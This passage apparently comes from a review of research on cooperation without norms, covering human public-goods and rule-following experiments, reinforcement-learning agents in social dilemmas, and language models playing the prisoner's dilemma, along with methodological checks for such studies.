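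Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, had instead attributed the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation, meaning that many people want to contribute when others do, but somewhat less than the others. For example, if everyone starts at 10 tokens and then contributes 80 percent of the previous round's average, they contribute 8 tokens in the second round and about 1.3 in the tenth. The group ends close to the norm-free prediction even though none of its members is confused or completely selfish.

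A falling average therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the test across 237 games is useful. Its result is good evidence that learning contributes to the decline, but some players may still have been cooperating conditionally. Confusion is also a less convincing explanation of punishment. Fehr and Gächter's students had a list of exactly what each punishment would cost them, and they still punished, mostly targeting people who had contributed less than others.

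### Following a rule with nothing to gain

A simpler task can reduce the problem of confusion. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reported experiments with 14,034 people, most of them online workers in the United States. Each person moved a circle across a screen to a finishing line. They started with 20 units, worth $1 in total, and lost one unit every second. On the way they came to a red traffic light, with the instruction, "The rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green". The light took 12 seconds to change.

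People were anonymous and alone, and they could go through the red light without harming anyone or being penalized. A self-interested agent without norms would go straight through, but between 55 and 70 percent of people waited, giving up about half of what they could have earned.

Some people who waited may not have been paying attention to the money. When the researchers asked questions beforehand to check that people understood how to earn more, the share who waited fell from 70 to about 58 percent. But the rest did not learn to break the rule with experience. Among people who answered those questions and did the task alone three times, 50 percent waited the first time, 63 percent the second and 59 percent the third. The share should have fallen if they had been learning to increase their income.

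People's expectations of one another explain part of this. Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do if different shares of other people followed the rule. The share who said they would wait rose from 28.5 percent when they imagined that hardly anyone else did to 56 percent when they imagined that most others did. Across these questions and similar ones about disapproval, about 23 percent would wait whatever others did or thought. This is close to how people with an internalised norm should behave, though the norm may be to follow an experimenter's instructions rather than to wait at lights.

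In a version where people watched recorded moves by earlier participants, seeing a single violator in a group of two or more reduced rule-following by around eight percentage points. But when all six of the people they watched broke the rule, 55 percent still followed it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following* that seeing violations leads to further violations.

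The researchers then added reasons to obey one at a time. The table compares the results with what a norm-free agent would do if it cared only about its average earnings.

| Consequence of breaking the rule | Norm-free prediction | People who followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55% |
| A charity loses a $1 donation | 0% | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 0% | 62% |
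| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 100% | 78% |

The norm-free model correctly predicts that the smaller penalty will make almost no difference and the larger one will increase obedience, but in every condition it is wrong about how many people obey. So a model can still usefully predict the effect of an incentive when it gets the starting level wrong, provided that the incentive doesn't change people's norms.

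### Incentives that displace norms

The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. After a few weeks of observation, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. A model of self-interested parents predicts that a fine will reduce lateness, or at worst have no effect. Instead, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres withdrew the fine.

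The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. In the earlier formula, U = π + wN, the fine lowered the material payoff from being late, but it also lowered w, the weight parents gave to the norm. Suppose being late would save a parent trouble worth 12 shekels but feel as bad as losing 15. The parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels removes the feeling of obligation, the parent gains 2 shekels on balance by being late, and so arrives late.

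A fine therefore backfires if it is smaller than the weight it removes. If the weight doesn't return when the fine ends, the parent no longer has a reason to be on time, which would explain why lateness stayed high. A fine of 20 shekels would have kept this parent punctual even without the norm, so a researcher who tested only large penalties could miss the effect.

Norm-free agents can't show this effect because they have no norm to lose, so a simulation containing only these agents will make small penalties look safer than they are. Adding agents that internalise norms solves the problem only if the weights they give those norms can change when the researcher introduces an incentive.

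Penalties don't always displace norms. In the traffic-light experiment, a 10 percent chance of losing everything did not reduce rule-following. Herrmann and colleagues also found less antisocial punishment in countries with a stronger rule of law, and suggested that formal law enforcement may make informal sanctions work better. A designer who plans to add an incentive where a norm already exists can test it on a small scale first, and should keep measuring after removing it. Without such measurements, the Haifa centres would have had no sign that the damage was lasting.

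## Using agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning changes each agent through its own experience, whereas in Axelrod's norms game individual agents stay the same and successful ones leave copies of themselves. A learning agent tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have brought it more reward. An agent whose reward counts only its own payoff is another kind of norm-free agent.

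In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate of the total future reward it can expect from each action in each situation. After every move, it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, much as the continuation probability does in a repeated game. Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the agent expects 20 points from defecting. It defects and earns 5, but its partner retaliates, and its highest estimate for any action in the new situation is 10. The estimate for defecting falls to 20 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 10 − 20) = 19.4. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. When there are too many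 situations to list, a neural network produces the estimates.

### Learning how to cooperate

A tournament program cooperates by choosing a move labelled "cooperate". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) that cooperation in real life is a matter of degree and takes many actions. Agents in a sequential social dilemma therefore have to learn both whether and how to cooperate.

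One of their environments, Gathering, is a grid where two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can step, turn, stand still or fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. No action is labelled "defect", so the researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired.

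After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where a hit removed a rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and recorded their average rewards. When these payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

Those payoffs don't reflect how hard each kind of behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than collecting apples peacefully, and agents with larger neural networks defected more. In Wolfpack, a hunting game where cooperation is the harder skill, agents with larger networks defected less. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a researcher could not have predicted this difference from the payoffs alone.

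In Gathering, agents with a higher discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, defected more, because the extra apples from removing a rival come only later. This was unexpected, since caring about the future helps sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why selfish learners often fail

Selfish learners may not reach cooperation even when it is an equilibrium. Early in training, a partner acts more or less at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating with such a partner earns an average of 1.5 points, while defecting earns 3. Both agents can therefore learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. The agents in Gathering also treated each other as part of the environment and did not account for each other's learning.

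In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated when cooperation is stable among self-interested Q-learners. In their donation game, a player can give up c points to provide b points to the other. If agents remember the previous round, permanent retaliation can be stable when the discount factor γ is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift can be stable when γ is above c/(b − c). If a player gives up 1 point to provide 4, these thresholds are 1/4 and 1/3. In simulations, agents could leave mutual defection and learn win-stay, lose-shift.

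Tit for tat is not stable under this kind of learning. Retaliating against a partner's isolated defection starts a series of alternating defections, so if γ is above c/b, the learner earns more by cooperating and stops retaliating.

Learning can also produce cooperation that the incentives don't support. In a single donation game, defecting always earns more than cooperating. Geng and colleagues found that agents could keep cooperating most of the time if they started with optimistic estimates and explored too little to correct them. With the same costs and benefits, this can happen when agents choose at random in less than half of their moves. Researchers should check whether cooperation persists when agents explore more.

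Training partners can determine whether selfish learners cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated strategies based only on the previous round. The agents learned to cooperate when the researchers didn't tell them whom they were facing. They learned to defect when the researchers told them, or trained them only against each other.

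Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to extortion. An agent that meets many unknown strategies learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. This makes it vulnerable to extortionate strategies like those of Press and Dyson. A second agent, trained against such an adaptive agent, learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

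Neither the agents that cooperated nor those that defected had norms, so a lack of norms does not explain why some defected. Unlike the entries in Axelrod's tournaments, the random strategies did not contain an author's idea of fairness. However, the researchers relied on their small neural networks playing as if the game had no fixed end, and more capable agents might learn to defect near the end.

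### Adding a dislike of unequal rewards

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave trained agents a social motive. Groups of five agents played two games, with apples again worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area picked bare. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Purely selfish agents did badly in both games.

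The researchers then made unequal rewards unpleasant, using a formula from behavioural economics:

utility = own reward − α × average shortfall − β × average lead

The weight α applies to falling behind, which resembles envy, and β applies to being ahead, which resembles guilt. Both averages are over all the other agents. Suppose one agent has 10 points and the other four have 6 each. With the most successful weights, an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, envy reduces each trailing agent's utility from 6 to 1, while guilt reduces the leader's from 10 to 9.8. In the games, agents compare running totals of recent rewards, so a single lead can lower utility over many steps.

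Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently cleaned. It worked only when every agent had it, because selfish agents could exploit the others. Envy worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because fining a free rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

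When Hughes and colleagues delayed the agents' feelings of guilt or envy, the benefit disappeared. These feelings therefore seem to have helped partly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise appear much later, which weakens the case that selfish agents failed only because of their motives. A selfish agent that was better at linking its actions to distant consequences might also learn restraint in Harvest, but better foresight might not be enough in Cleanup, because an agent still gains by leaving the cleaning to others.

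The inequity-averse agents could also observe everyone's recent rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) describes agents that instead estimate other agents' rewards from their own experience. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

These agents are no longer self-regarding, because their utility depends on how rewards are distributed. They still don't follow a norm, because their utility doesn't depend on whether anyone obeyed a rule.

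### Learning from a silly rule

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to obey and enforce a rule. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time. The agents moved around a grid eating berries of various colours, worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. By then an agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

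An agent could fire a punishing beam that took 35 points from its target and normally took 20 from the agent that fired it. An agent that ate a taboo berry changed colour in the other agents' view but not in its own. Any agent that then punished it gained a net 15 points. The researchers compared three conditions.

| Condition | Taboo berries |
|---|---|
| No rules | None |
| Important rule | The poisonous berry |
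| Silly rule | The poisonous berry and one harmless berry |

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. In the other two conditions they did, because punishment followed much sooner than the poison's effects. After early training, these groups also earned more total reward, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment.

Surprisingly, groups with the silly rule did best for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and in the fourth, fifth and sixth, these groups earned significantly more than groups with only the important rule. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods remained significant after a correction for testing ten periods. The advantage was temporary, so the silly rule mainly sped up learning.

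The extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, so practice with the silly rule also improved enforcement of the important one. Reliable punishment then taught agents which berries to avoid. Punishment rose first and then fell as agents ate fewer taboo berries, which supports this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more often early in training spent much less time poisoned later. This relationship was weaker and not statistically significant in populations that also had the silly rule.

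The experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would start to enforce rules without a reward. In Axelrod's norms game, an agent loses 2 points for punishing a defector. Here it gains 15, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. Köster and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown punishment would evolve. The game isn't a social dilemma about food either, because berries are plentiful and the poison harms only the agent that eats it. The important rule makes up for missing knowledge, since a selfish agent that knew which berry was poisonous would avoid it without a taboo.

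### Whether the trained agents have norms

A trained population has a norm by Axelrod's definition, because its members usually avoid taboo berries and punish those who eat them. Bicchieri's definition requires beliefs about what others expect, and there is no evidence that the agents have these, since an agent could learn to predict punishment without them. Definitions based on values don't clearly apply either, because the program decides which berries are taboo and nothing suggests that the agents consider eating them wrong.

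An earlier version of the study by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), called the condition without rules "norm-free". The term describes the environment rather than the agents, which maximise their own reward in all three conditions. The researchers did not need to assume that the agents understood rules or preferred to follow them.

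Whether the agents are norm-free, in the sense of giving rules no weight, depends on what the reward for punishing represents. Köster and colleagues allowed for both an external reward and an inner one. Medieval Iceland offered an external reward: people could take an outlaw's property, so even a purely selfish person had a reason to enforce the law. If the 15 points instead represent satisfaction at seeing an offender punished, the agents have an internalised norm of enforcement, because Axelrod counted a norm as internalised when punishing became a gain.

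The researchers also placed trained agents alone in an empty room with a single berry. Agents trained under the silly rule tended to avoid the harmless taboo berry, although nobody was there to punish them. They may have internalised the rule as a norm, or they may simply have kept a habit that no longer benefited them, much as tit for tat does in a final encounter. Habit is a possible explanation because the agents could not learn during the test, and in training there had always been others who might punish them. A researcher could distinguish a habit from a norm by continuing to train the agents in the empty room. An agent that gives the rule no weight should eventually learn that the berry is safe to eat.

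### Modelling the partner and sharing rewards

Some recent methods help selfish learners cooperate by changing the partner they face. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) designed an agent for two-player games that predicts how its partner will respond to each of its actions. The agent estimates the partner's future reward by treating the partner's position as its own. It learns a cooperative policy, which adds a multiple of this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile policy, which subtracts a multiple of the estimate. It switches between them depending on how cooperative the partner seems.

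Morri and colleagues report that one agent with reciprocity built into its decision rule can induce cooperation in ordinary selfish learners that would otherwise defect. Only the ordinary learners are norm-free in this setup. Odouard and colleagues similarly find that a few internalisers can make cooperation profitable for everyone else.

Reward transfer changes the incentives directly by having agents agree in advance to give one another a fixed share of their earnings. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) define a game's self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation is still the best choice for each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, suppose each player keeps a share s and gives the rest to the other. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 5s points, while mutual cooperation still earns each player 3, so cooperating is better when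 s is below 0.6. Cooperating with a defector earns 5(1 − s), which is better than the 1 point from mutual defection when s is below 0.8. Both conditions hold when s is below 0.6, so the self-interest level is 60 percent.

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated this level for trained agents. To reduce failures caused by a lack of skill, they first trained a single agent and then added others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, a game much like Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apples, while groups of five to seven picked the patches bare. An agent gets the full benefit of each apple it takes but bears only part of the loss from slower regrowth, and that part shrinks as the group grows.

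The researchers then gradually reduced the share of reward that the selfish agents kept. The table gives the results for a game with seven agents.

| Share of own reward kept | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| 46% | 208 |
| 33% | 295 |
| 29% | 540 |
| 25% | 510 |
| 22% | 524 |

Total reward almost doubled when the share of its own reward that each agent kept fell from 33 to 29 percent, and further sharing brought no clear improvement. At 29 percent, each agent still weighted its own reward two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's. These agents cooperated without norms, but only because the researchers had made each agent's reward depend partly on the others' rewards.

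The researchers imposed the sharing, so the experiment doesn't show that selfish agents would agree to share or keep the agreement. The 2023 study argues that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt built-in social motives, and presents reward transfer as a voluntary alternative. It suggests that legal contracts could enforce the agreement, or that people might keep it to protect their reputation or follow convention. If agents keep the agreement only because they think promises should be kept, their cooperation still depends on an internalised norm.

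## Using language models as self-interested agents

Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, so they begin a game with a great deal of information about people, whereas the learners in the last section begin training with none. To use a language model as a player, researchers describe the game in words, list the moves so far and ask for the next one. They often also tell it to earn as many points as it can, and then treat it as a self-interested agent.

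That instruction doesn't make the model norm-free. In the earlier simulations, payoffs either drove an agent's choices or decided which strategies spread. A language model's points normally do neither, because the model stays the same whatever it scores. In the formula U = π + wN, the researcher has asked for a w of zero but can't directly check that the model complies. Even a model that defects whenever defecting earns more points may simply be obeying the researcher, just as some people may have been obeying the experimenter when they lost money by waiting at a red light.

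### Where a model's norms come from

Human writing often praises cooperation and condemns betrayal, and a model can absorb these attitudes before instruction tuning, the later training in which developers teach it to respond to requests. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, examined the internal computations of several open models during the prisoner's dilemma. In Llama 3 8B, the first three-quarters of the network favoured defection. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent, before the last layer reduced it to 39 percent. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the probability was still 82 percent after the last layer. This late shift towards cooperation existed before instruction tuning.

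Later training can strengthen or weaken such tendencies, since developers reward answers that people find helpful and acceptable. Affonso (2026) found in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did. Differences in training could explain this, but comparing finished models can't identify the cause.

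A model may also recognise the game and know the famous strategies. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) called the moves Green and Blue and used payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2 instead of Axelrod's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 still named tit for tat when explaining some of their moves.

Recognizing the game can also lead a model to defect. Llama 3 8B cooperated in 2 percent of its moves when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos named the prisoner's dilemma, but in an average of 51 percent when they presented the same payoffs as an unnamed task. A model's cooperation or defection is therefore weak evidence about whether agents can cooperate without norms.

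### Two tournaments from 2025

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in seven evolutionary tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Six began with 24 agents: two copies each of two language models and ten classical strategies, such as tit for tat and permanent retaliation. Each tournament had five phases, and the higher-scoring kinds of agent gained copies between phases. The researchers told the models the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the game would end after each round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

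| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

A 75 percent chance of ending after each round is too high for steady cooperation to be an equilibrium. Against tit for tat, constant defection earns an expected 5.3 points and steady cooperation earns 4. Gemini defected almost every time and ended with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than it had in longer games, and it had died out by the third phase. In one explanation it mentioned the 75 percent chance and still chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust". Although it was told to maximise its score, it didn't act like an agent that cares only about its score.

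Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 of these explanations and had two other language models classify a tenth of them. In the tournament with the shortest games, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified explanations mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. The researchers concluded that this reasoning guided the models' moves. They also argued that memorised answers would help little when games end at random and some opponents are other language models.

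Gemini responded to shorter games as one would expect a payoff maximiser to. But writing about the prisoner's dilemma routinely advises defecting when the future matters little, so Gemini could have learned to do so there. Its explanations don't show whether it was maximising its payoff or following that advice, because, as de Melo and colleagues caution, a model's justification may not reflect how it chose. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of the main tournaments only once.

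*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) set language models against 240 classical strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, and each pair played 20 times. The models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive some of it, much like tit for tat.

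The instructions called the game an iterated prisoner's dilemma and the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so the models could have recalled how to play well against strategies that researchers have discussed for decades. Singh and colleagues had tried several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, so the tournament can't show how much the wording matters.

They also had ten people play against an opponent that changed its strategy partway through. In their results table, the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, but they write in the introduction that the models were slower. The comparison is weak evidence because it included only ten people and its results are reported inconsistently.

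### Differences between developers

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of them about cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 played much like tit for tat, cooperating 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after its partner had defected.

Cooperation rates could differ greatly between models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and its GPT-5 Mini 6 percent, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8 percent of the time and its Gemini 3 Flash 57 percent. Some of the differences between models may come from their opponents, because nine of the most capable models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the other 16 also played one another.

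Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had models write complete strategies instead of choosing single moves, a method that Willis, Du and colleagues introduced. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs. A population of 12 agents, four of each attitude, then evolved according to payoffs until one attitude took over.

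Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this with three ways of requesting the strategies, which made 12 combinations of model and wording. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of them, though several were near ties with the neutral attitude. When the population began with eight aggressive agents and a tenth of all moves went wrong, the aggressive attitude won between 52 and 77 percent of runs, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance.

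The language models in this design write the strategies, as the entrants did in Axelrod's tournaments. Like those entrants, they already know about reciprocity, so their pool of strategies has the same weakness as one written by people.

Zúñiga Bolívar's *Not a Monolith* (2026) covered models from four Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. In the earlier study, each model had programmed its own strategies, so differences between models could reflect programming skill. In this one, GPT-5.4 Mini programmed all of them. With the most direct wording, the aggressive attitude won 1 percent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the Chinese and Western averages were both 5 percent. The cooperative attitude won most often in six of 12 combinations, but in nine of 12 when a different model did the programming. Researchers using this method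 should therefore try more than one model as the programmer.

### A shared resource with unstated payoffs

A payoff table can help a model recognise a game. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a 2026 conference paper by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, leaves the table out. The agents fish in a shared lake, where the fish grow back more slowly when few remain. An agent's catch depends on its effort and on how many fish are left, but the agents have to work out how from their own results and from what they see of others. They can also punish one another, though this lowers their own payoff, and in each round they propose rules for the group and vote on them.

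Leaving out the payoffs tests whether agents can learn to fish sustainably from experience, because they can't recall the answer to a game they know. It doesn't remove their norms, since overfishing is a familiar cautionary tale and the researchers explicitly asked the agents to propose norms. Failure also becomes harder to interpret, because the agents may exhaust the lake out of greed or by misjudging how fast the fish grow back.

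Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, starting each agent with either a selfish norm, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", or an altruistic one, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". They ran each condition ten times, for up to 50 rounds per run. When fish grew back slowly, populations of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Populations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B soon collapsed whichever norm they started with.

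When fish grew back quickly, populations of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o agents lasted about 30 rounds regardless of the starting norm. DeepSeek-R1 populations often lasted all 50 rounds, especially when they started out selfish, and some altruistic populations of smaller models starved because they caught too little. Agents' final norms also depended more on the model than on the starting norm. Models therefore kept much of their own tendencies even when instructed to be selfish.

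The researchers then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Without voting or information about successful neighbours, populations lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all versions of the design. With voting alone, populations that started out selfish lasted 38.2 rounds. Voting gives the group a shared norm, which suggests that norms helped agents with selfish instructions cooperate.

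### Competition between groups

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether rivalry between groups makes language models more cooperative. Six copies of one model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either as individuals or in two teams of three. The instructions changed along with the tournament structure. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

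| Opponents | Stated goal | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no teams | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Other team only | Highest group score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both teams | Highest group and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke attributed the rise for Qwen3 and Phi-4 in the last row to the combination of repeated play and group rivalry. But the change of goal could explain the rise without rivalry. With the Axelrod payoffs the agents received, cooperating with a teammate who cooperates earns the team 6 points, and defecting earns it 5. If the teammate defects, cooperating earns the team 5 points, and defecting earns it 2. An agent that counts its team's points therefore has no dilemma when it plays a teammate. Most of the extra cooperation occurred between teammates, which fits this explanation. To isolate the effect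 of rivalry, a researcher would have to keep the goal of a high personal score in all three conditions.

### Checks for a study with language models

#### Rename the moves

Words such as "cooperate" express approval unrelated to payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed features of the familiar game one after another and recorded how often a model cooperated with a copy of itself over 50 rounds.

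| Presentation | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves also renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models kept cooperating almost all the time until the researchers replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect". Hiding only the name of the game would not have revealed this. In six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, the same models cooperated 0 to 39 percent of the time.

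Affonso, de Melo and colleagues, and Tonini and Galke also used neutral labels. Some of the newer models in the first two studies still cooperated often, so the wording of the labels can't explain all cooperation by language models.

#### Disguise the story

A researcher can present the same choices as, for example, a trade negotiation, which Zúñiga Bolívar did in one of the three ways of requesting strategies. With this framing, the aggressive attitude won more often for all four models in populations that began with equal shares of each attitude. Its share of wins rose from 2 to 24 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2 to 12 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, but only from 2 to 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

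A new story can also introduce its own norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier finding that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to context, such as whether it was dealing with a casual friend or a diplomatic partner. It is safer to use several stories and see which results hold in all of them.

#### Change the payoffs

If a model is repeating a familiar strategy, it should keep using it even after the payoffs change to make it a poor choice. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff by the same number, which can show whether the size of the stakes matters but leaves the best strategy unchanged.

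De Melo and colleagues used a "harmony game", in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the other player does. A self-interested player therefore has no reason to retaliate, yet Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o explained one defection by noting that both players had defected in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated. This shows that the newer models attended to the payoffs, but not whether they were selfish or cooperative, because both kinds of agent should behave alike in this game.

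A better test for selfishness uses a game in which steady cooperation earns less than another strategy. With a continuation probability of 0.9, a partner who plays tit for tat and a temptation payoff of 5.9 instead of 5, alternating between defection and cooperation earns about 31.1 points and steady cooperation earns 30. The gap is larger if the game is likely to end soon, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest games, where GPT-4o mini failed this test.

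#### Announce a last round

In the last round, defecting earns more and nobody can retaliate. Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from above 54 percent in the ninth round to zero. Kreps and colleagues' theory predicts Gemini's pattern for a selfish player protecting its reputation. De Melo and colleagues observed a similar contrast after 20 rounds with a generous partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected.

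Affonso suggested that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but could not rule out that they don't reason backwards from the end of the game. The second explanation is less convincing for the last round, where a player only has to compare two payoffs.

#### Compare selfish with neutral instructions

Affonso's prompts gave the rules, the history and a request for a choice. They did not tell the model to be selfish, so cooperating in the last round did not go against such an instruction. A researcher can test whether the instruction matters by running the same game with and without it. If last-round cooperation is the same in both versions, the instruction has not made the agent self-interested. If it falls to zero, the model can at least act selfishly on request, though its earlier moves may still reflect training text about how people respond.

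Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but didn't do so on a large scale. Gupta and colleagues compared selfish with altruistic starting norms, which shows that instructions can matter but not how a model behaves without them. Zúñiga Bolívar comes closer to showing this by using a neutral attitude, although the model was asked to adopt that too.

#### Repeat across models and wordings

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed, varies how the prompt describes the agent's character, the game and the past moves, and runs each version 30 times. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar design with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2.

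Both of these studies count an answer as a defection if the program still can't read it after one retry, so a model that formats its answers badly will look selfish. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) instead repeats the question until the model gives a valid answer. Researchers should report how often answers are unreadable, whichever rule they choose.

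### When language models are the right subject

Language models are the right subject if the question is how AI agents behave. Companies already use them to shop on behalf of customers, and some researchers expect them to negotiate contracts. A firm that wants to know whether its purchasing agent will keep to a deal has no reason to remove the norms the model has learned, since they are part of the agent it is using. The checks are still useful, because a real negotiation has no moves labelled "cooperate", and a result that depends on this label won't apply there.

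A test of this kind should include the partners that the agent will meet. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired Llama 3 8B with any of the larger models in the named prisoner's dilemma, both models soon defected almost all the time, although the larger models always cooperated with one another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) mixes newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, in a collective-risk dilemma, in which everyone may lose if the group contributes too little. Its results also depend greatly on which two models share a group.

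Differences in the last round also matter in practice. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knows which model they are dealing with could choose the best moment to defect. A firm should also repeat its tests whenever it changes models. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, for example, would have replaced an agent that cooperated in half of Affonso's trials with one that rarely cooperated.

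## Judging what a result shows about the need for norms

When norm-free agents cooperate, a researcher may want to conclude that people could do without norms too. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The agents in the simulation have no norms.
2. They cooperate.
3. The simulation resembles the real case in everything that matters for cooperation.

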